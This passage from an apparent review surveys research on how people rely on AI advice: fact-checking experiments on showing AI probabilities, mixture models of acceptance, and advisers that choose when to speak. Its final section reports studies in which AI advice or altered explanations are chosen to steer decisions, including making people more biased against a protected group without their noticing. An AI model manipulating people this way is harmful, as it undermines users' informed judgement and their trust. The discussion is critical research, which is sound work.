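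*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a model with two abilities fit the data clearly better than a model with one, with a difference in predictive fit of 50.9 (standard error 10.2). But the ability to work with an AI combines asking good questions, recognising good answers and being willing to switch, so it can't replace α. Someone who asks clear questions but believes every answer could have the same score as someone who asks poor questions but judges the answers well.

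Riedl and Weidmann also found that less able people gained the most. This can happen even if everyone uses the AI in the same way, with the same switching probability α. If α is 0.6 and the AI is right, someone who would be right 30% of the time alone gains 42 percentage points, and someone who would be right 80% of the time gains 12.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* uses the same research to argue that people don't just hand questions over to the AI. If they did, using it should help them only on questions it could solve. But people who gained more on those questions also tended to gain more on the ones it could not solve, with a correlation of 0.80. Chang and colleagues' conversations suggest, however, that an AI that fails a question in a standard test may still answer it correctly when asked differently. People who ask well could therefore gain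 on both kinds of question even if they just copy its answers.

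## Predicting responses to advice without recovering the hidden quantities

If Ana's editor only has to decide which claims to give her and what to show her, he needs to know how often she will be right under each arrangement. He can measure much of that directly, and he may not care why she switches to the AI's answer.

### Accuracy at each level of AI certainty

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky designed their fact-checking experiment around a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x that the statement is true. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide when V(x) is higher than that, and the designer should automate the decision when it is lower. The table uses estimates from the first stage of the experiment.

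| AI's probability (x) | Person who sees x, V(x) | AI alone | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 65% | 67% | 65% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

A person who updated ideally on the AI's advice would never do worse than the AI alone. Automation therefore helps here only because people respond too little to the AI, and the designer doesn't have to know why they do.

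V can also help decide what to disclose. Suppose half the statements in a batch have an x of 24% and half have an x of 81%. People who see the x for each statement should be right 76% of the time on average, while people who see only the batch average, about 53%, should be right about 63% of the time. Showing each probability is at least as good as showing the average whenever V is convex (curves upwards), as it appeared to be in this experiment.

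V could have a different shape if people stopped checking when the AI seemed confident. If they were only 60% accurate when the AI gave a probability of 24% or 81%, showing them the average would be better than showing the individual probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which people did better with a less precise AI because they worked harder. Their own participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this drop was not enough to make hiding the probabilities worthwhile.

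### Five designs, predicted and tested

The researchers used V to predict how accurate five designs would be, then tested them on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each design, in random order.

| Design | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69% | The AI's probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
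| AI decides below 39% and above 68% | That 57% of the rest were true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | That 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. But the third row only repeats the first stage with new people, so it doesn't test whether V can predict a new design. In the first two rows, the AI decided more than half the statements, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those from its calibrated probabilities. The 0.2-point error in the first row therefore corresponds to an error of about half a point in predicting what people did. Together, the differences between the predictions and the results are larger than chance alone would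 usually produce (p = 0.01).

The design with three probabilities provides better evidence. When people saw "24%", they were right 73% of the time, as predicted. When they saw "81%", they were right 78% of the time, against a prediction of 79%. Forecasts based on people's accuracy on the same statements without the AI's assessments would have been 61% and 74%.

The best design was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Almost all of that gain came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Asking people for their own probabilities would not have helped much either, since a statistical model that combined people's reports with the AI's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as the best design.

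### When V would change

These predictions assume that V does not depend on the disclosure policy. A displayed 70% must have the same effect whether the AI gave that statement a probability of 70% or the number is an average over statements it gave 50% and 90%. The predictions also assume that the wording does not matter. The experiment did not test the assumption about wording, because every message was a probability rather than a phrase such as "likely false".

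The assumption can fail if people and the AI have the same evidence. In an extreme case, suppose they always reach the same probability. If the AI displays 50% because that is its probability for the statement, the person also reaches 50% and will be right half the time. But the AI might display 50% as an average over a group of statements, having correctly assigned 100% to half of them and 0% to the rest. The person would reach the same probabilities for the individual statements and always be right. V(50%) would then be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

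People's evidence overlapped only slightly with GPT-4o's, but the overlap may explain the largest error in the table. Statements the AI was sure about were also a little easier for people. V(65%) comes from statements the AI was fairly unsure about, so it underestimates how well people do when they see "65%" for every statement. The error could be larger for radiologists, who look at the same X-ray as the AI.

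V may also change as people gain experience. Participants in both stages learned the right answer after every statement, so their V might not apply to fact-checkers who rarely find out whether they were right.

### Replacing the AI without new participants

If V describes people and not a particular AI, a designer can reuse it when a better model appears, because the new model changes only how often the AI gives each probability. In the August 2026 version of their study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reused V for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, using 5,000 of the statements.

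| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Requiring a person to make every decision slightly raised accuracy with GPT-4o, but would lower it by more than three points with Sol. The best design would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but most of these would be close to the cut-offs, where people are hardly better than the AI.

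Nobody has tested the Sol column with people. It assumes that a person who sees "50%" from Sol will be right as often as one who saw "50%" from GPT-4o. But the statements that remain difficult for a much better AI may be harder for people too, and the small remaining benefit of human judgement could then disappear. Some of these statements may also have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

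### Types of people

V averages over everyone who sees a given probability. The researchers found that V differed predictably between people, depending for example on their accuracy on the first few statements. However, adapting the design to these differences barely raised predicted accuracy. Forecasts for individuals are more useful when an AI has to decide how to advise a particular person.

Many models of reliance describe one average person. This works badly if, for example, half of users accept 90% of advice and the other half accept 10%. Such a model predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for every user. A model with two types also starts at 50%, but it updates as it observes each person. After someone accepts two pieces of advice, the probability that she belongs to the first type is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 99%, and the model predicts an 89% chance that she will accept the next piece.

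In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) built a more detailed model of this kind. Each type has its own way of judging cases unaided, a perceived penalty for mistakes (β) and a sensitivity to differences in expected benefit (δ). To estimate how likely the AI's answer is to be right, a person averages the AI's confidence in that answer with her own. If Ana is 60% sure that a claim is true and the AI is 80% sure that it is false, her confidence in the AI's answer is 40%, so she estimates its chance of being right as (40% + 80%) / 2 = 60%. She then compares the expected benefits of accepting and rejecting it, and the larger the difference, the more likely she is to choose the better option. The model assigns a type to each decision, so the same person can behave like one type on one case and another on the next.

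Lu and colleagues report that the mixture predicted decisions better than the comparison methods in data from several kinds of task. Most people seemed to weigh mistakes heavily and to be highly sensitive to differences in benefit, and these two traits tended to occur together.

Better predictions do not show that people really differ in these two ways. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β, whether Ana accepted or rejected the advice. If she thinks the AI's answer is right with probability c, the log-odds that she accepts it are

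δ(1 + β)(2c − 1).

Ana then accepts the answer with a probability of 69% whether the penalty is 1 and the sensitivity is 2, or the penalty is 3 and the sensitivity is 1. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting what she will do next, but it would matter to someone who wanted to change her behaviour by lowering the penalty.

### Advice as a change in what people look at

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model advice as changing how people weigh the features of a case. They asked 202 online workers to judge whether patients had diabetes from six features: age, gender, history of heart disease, body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. The AI was right 87% of the time. Each person judged 30 patients, either alone or with one of three kinds of help.

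In the model, a person multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of diabetes. If the AI says "diabetes", someone inclined to trust it raises her weights, and raises them more when the AI is more confident. Suppose a patient's features, each scaled from 0 to 1, add up to 2, and the person's own log-odds are −0.4, a probability of 40%. If she would raise every weight by 0.3 for a fully confident AI, and the AI is 90% confident, her log-odds rise by 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.54. They are now 0.14, a probability of 53%, so she answers "diabetes". Oddly, the same advice has less effect when a patient's features are low. If they added up to 1, her log-odds would rise by only 0.27 and she would keep her original answer.

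The researchers estimated the starting weights from the people who worked alone. For everyone else, they used half of each person's decisions to estimate how advice changed the weights, and the other half to test the predictions.

| Kind of help | This model | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and the AI's confidence shown at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 82.5% | 81.2% |
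| Only the two most important features highlighted | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The figures are the share of decisions predicted correctly. The new model was compared with four general-purpose prediction methods and, for advice shown at once, with a model of costs and benefits, which scored 73.9%. The general-purpose methods had to learn each person's behaviour from about 15 decisions, whereas the new model already included a description of how people judge patients unaided. Its advantage may come from this prior information rather than from treating advice as a change in weights.

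The comparison also leaves out a simple rule for the second row, predicting that everybody keeps their first answer. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people changed their answers only about 10% of the time, so this rule would have been right about 90% of the time. The diabetes task may be different, but any model that predicts final answers should have to beat this rule.

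Li and colleagues also found that advice that appeared immediately seemed to have more influence on people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking. However, the model's starting weights came from other people. Someone who is better than average at diagnosing diabetes would agree with an accurate AI more often even if she ignored it, and the model would count this as influence. When people answered first and the AI contradicted them, reflective and intuitive people did not differ significantly.

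### Advisers that choose when to speak

A forecast of acceptance can also help an AI decide whether to give advice at all. Suppose that Ana disagrees with an AI that would be right with probability q, and that she would accept its advice with probability a. If the AI stays silent, she is wrong with probability q. If it speaks, she is wrong with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, and she also spends time on the disagreement. Let that time be as costly as a fraction k of a mistake. Speaking is then worthwhile if

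a(2q − 1) > k.

For example, suppose q is 80% and k is 0.1, so that ten disagreements are as bad as one mistake. If Ana would accept the advice 34% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.34 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20, which is more than k, so the AI should give the advice. If she would accept it only 10% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.06, which is less than k, so the AI should withhold the advice even though it is probably right.

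*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes TeamRules, an adviser built on a similar principle. It learns a set of if-then rules from past cases, the person's past decisions and a model of when she accepts advice. Training starts with no rules, so the person decides everything, then adds and removes rules to find a set that lowers the expected loss of the person and the AI together. This version gives advice only if the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%.

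It was tested on five data sets with simulated people. The next table shows the share of wrong decisions on loan applications, assuming that disagreements carry no penalty and that the adviser has exact information about when each person accepts advice.

| When the simulated person accepts advice | Alone | TeamRules | Rules that use only her past decisions | Rules that ignore her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
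| Only where she is weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Mostly where she is weak | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Only where she is strong | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

Someone who takes advice only when she needs it does best with an adviser that always gives it. TeamRules is most useful for the person in the last row, because it learns to withhold advice from her. TeamRules still generally did better than the rules based only on past decisions when, instead of perfect knowledge of acceptance, it used models that predicted acceptance correctly 60 to 85% of the time, depending on the setting.

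*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) tests TeamRules, an adviser that weighs the expected benefit of giving advice against its cost, as in the formula above. It predicts whether a person will accept the advice from how confident the person and the AI are. The paper compares TeamRules with an adviser trained only for accuracy, which always gives advice, and with versions that ignore acceptance, the cost of disagreements or both. The tests used simulated people and data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. On their own, the accuracy-only model was right 71 to 79% of the time and the simulated people 70 to 83%. TeamRules generally added the most value and avoided making people worse off, whereas the accuracy-only adviser often did harm even when it was more accurate than the person.

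One simulated doctor was right about heart disease in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about both. Women were the subject of 65% of TeamRules' advice, although most patients were men. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the accuracy-only adviser, because TeamRules had learned to give advice when it had a rule reliable enough to overcome the doctor's confidence.

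These results show that the method works if people behave as the simulation assumes, but real people may respond to the adviser's policy. If Ana notices that the AI gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will change her mind, she may take the absence of advice as agreement, or become wary whenever advice appears. Her chance of accepting advice would then differ from the chance the adviser learned, just as V would change if people responded to how a designer chose what to show them. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment may be an example of this.

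### Accepted advice and right advice

An adviser can predict acceptance well and still misjudge when to speak. The formula treats Ana as equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. With a hit rate of HR and a false alarm rate of FAR, the benefit of speaking, before the cost of the disagreement, is

q × HR − (1 − q) × FAR.

Pooled across the ten data sets, people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. At these rates, if an AI is right in only 40% of a certain kind of disagreement, people would accept about 26% of its advice. A prediction based only on this overall acceptance rate would be that giving the advice lowers accuracy by five percentage points. It would actually raise accuracy by 1.6 points, because people reject wrong advice more often than correct advice. Predicting this requires data on which accepted advice was right, in addition to a record of acceptances.

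Whether advice helps also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In another simulation by Wolczynski and colleagues, a missed case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. TeamRules corrected 70% of the doctor's missed cases, compared with 26% for the accuracy-only adviser. But in doing so it caused many false alarms, and the doctor made 17.6% more mistakes in total than she would have alone. When it contradicted her, it was right only 35% of the time. Its advice was still worth following, because under the acceptance rule advice needs to be right only a quarter of the time when a missed case is three times as bad. A hospital that measured only accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that the adviser was failing. Measuring how often the doctor accepted the advice wouldn't be enough either, because it wouldn't show whether patients were better off.

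Forecasts also don't explain mistakes. If people are less accurate than the AI at an x of 81%, a designer can see from V that those cases should be automated. But a manager who has to keep people in charge can't work out from V whether to teach them about the AI's accuracy or about the limits of their own judgement.

### From prediction to persuasion

Someone who can predict which advice a person will accept can choose advice for its effect. *The Value of AI Advice* explicitly aims to do this, training its advisers to give advice that is "sufficiently" convincing as well as accurate. As a safeguard, the confidence shown to the person is a truthful description of the rule, giving the share of past cases covered by the rule in which it was right. The paper also recommends testing each adviser where mistakes can do no harm before using it for real decisions.

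An accurate confidence figure can still mislead a doctor. In the simulation with a high penalty for missed cases, the average confidence shown with contradictory advice was 87%, but that advice was right only 35% of the time. The main reason is that a rule is less accurate when a good doctor disagrees with it than it is over all cases. If a rule is right 86% of the time, a doctor is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the rule is right in only 24% of their disagreements. A doctor would allow for this if she correctly combined the rule's confidence with her own evidence, but not if she read 87% as the chance that she was wrong.

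Others could use the same methods to do harm. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trained models of how people use an AI's recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations to steer people's decisions. The altered explanations improved decisions in most tasks when the aim was to help, but made people more biased against a protected group when the aim was to do harm. People generally didn't notice anything unusual about the explanations.

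The best design calculated from V also depends on the designer's goal. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that if the goal was for people to follow the AI rather than to be right, the best design was a signal with only two values, which didn't show how sure the AI was about each statement. Their main designs use only calibrated probabilities, but they also analyse exaggerated ones that would offset people's tendency to respond too little. They warn that the benefit of exaggeration may wear off as people learn that the numbers are wrong. The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people may learn this only if they find out what was true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky leave persuasion by designers whose goals differ from the user's to future research.
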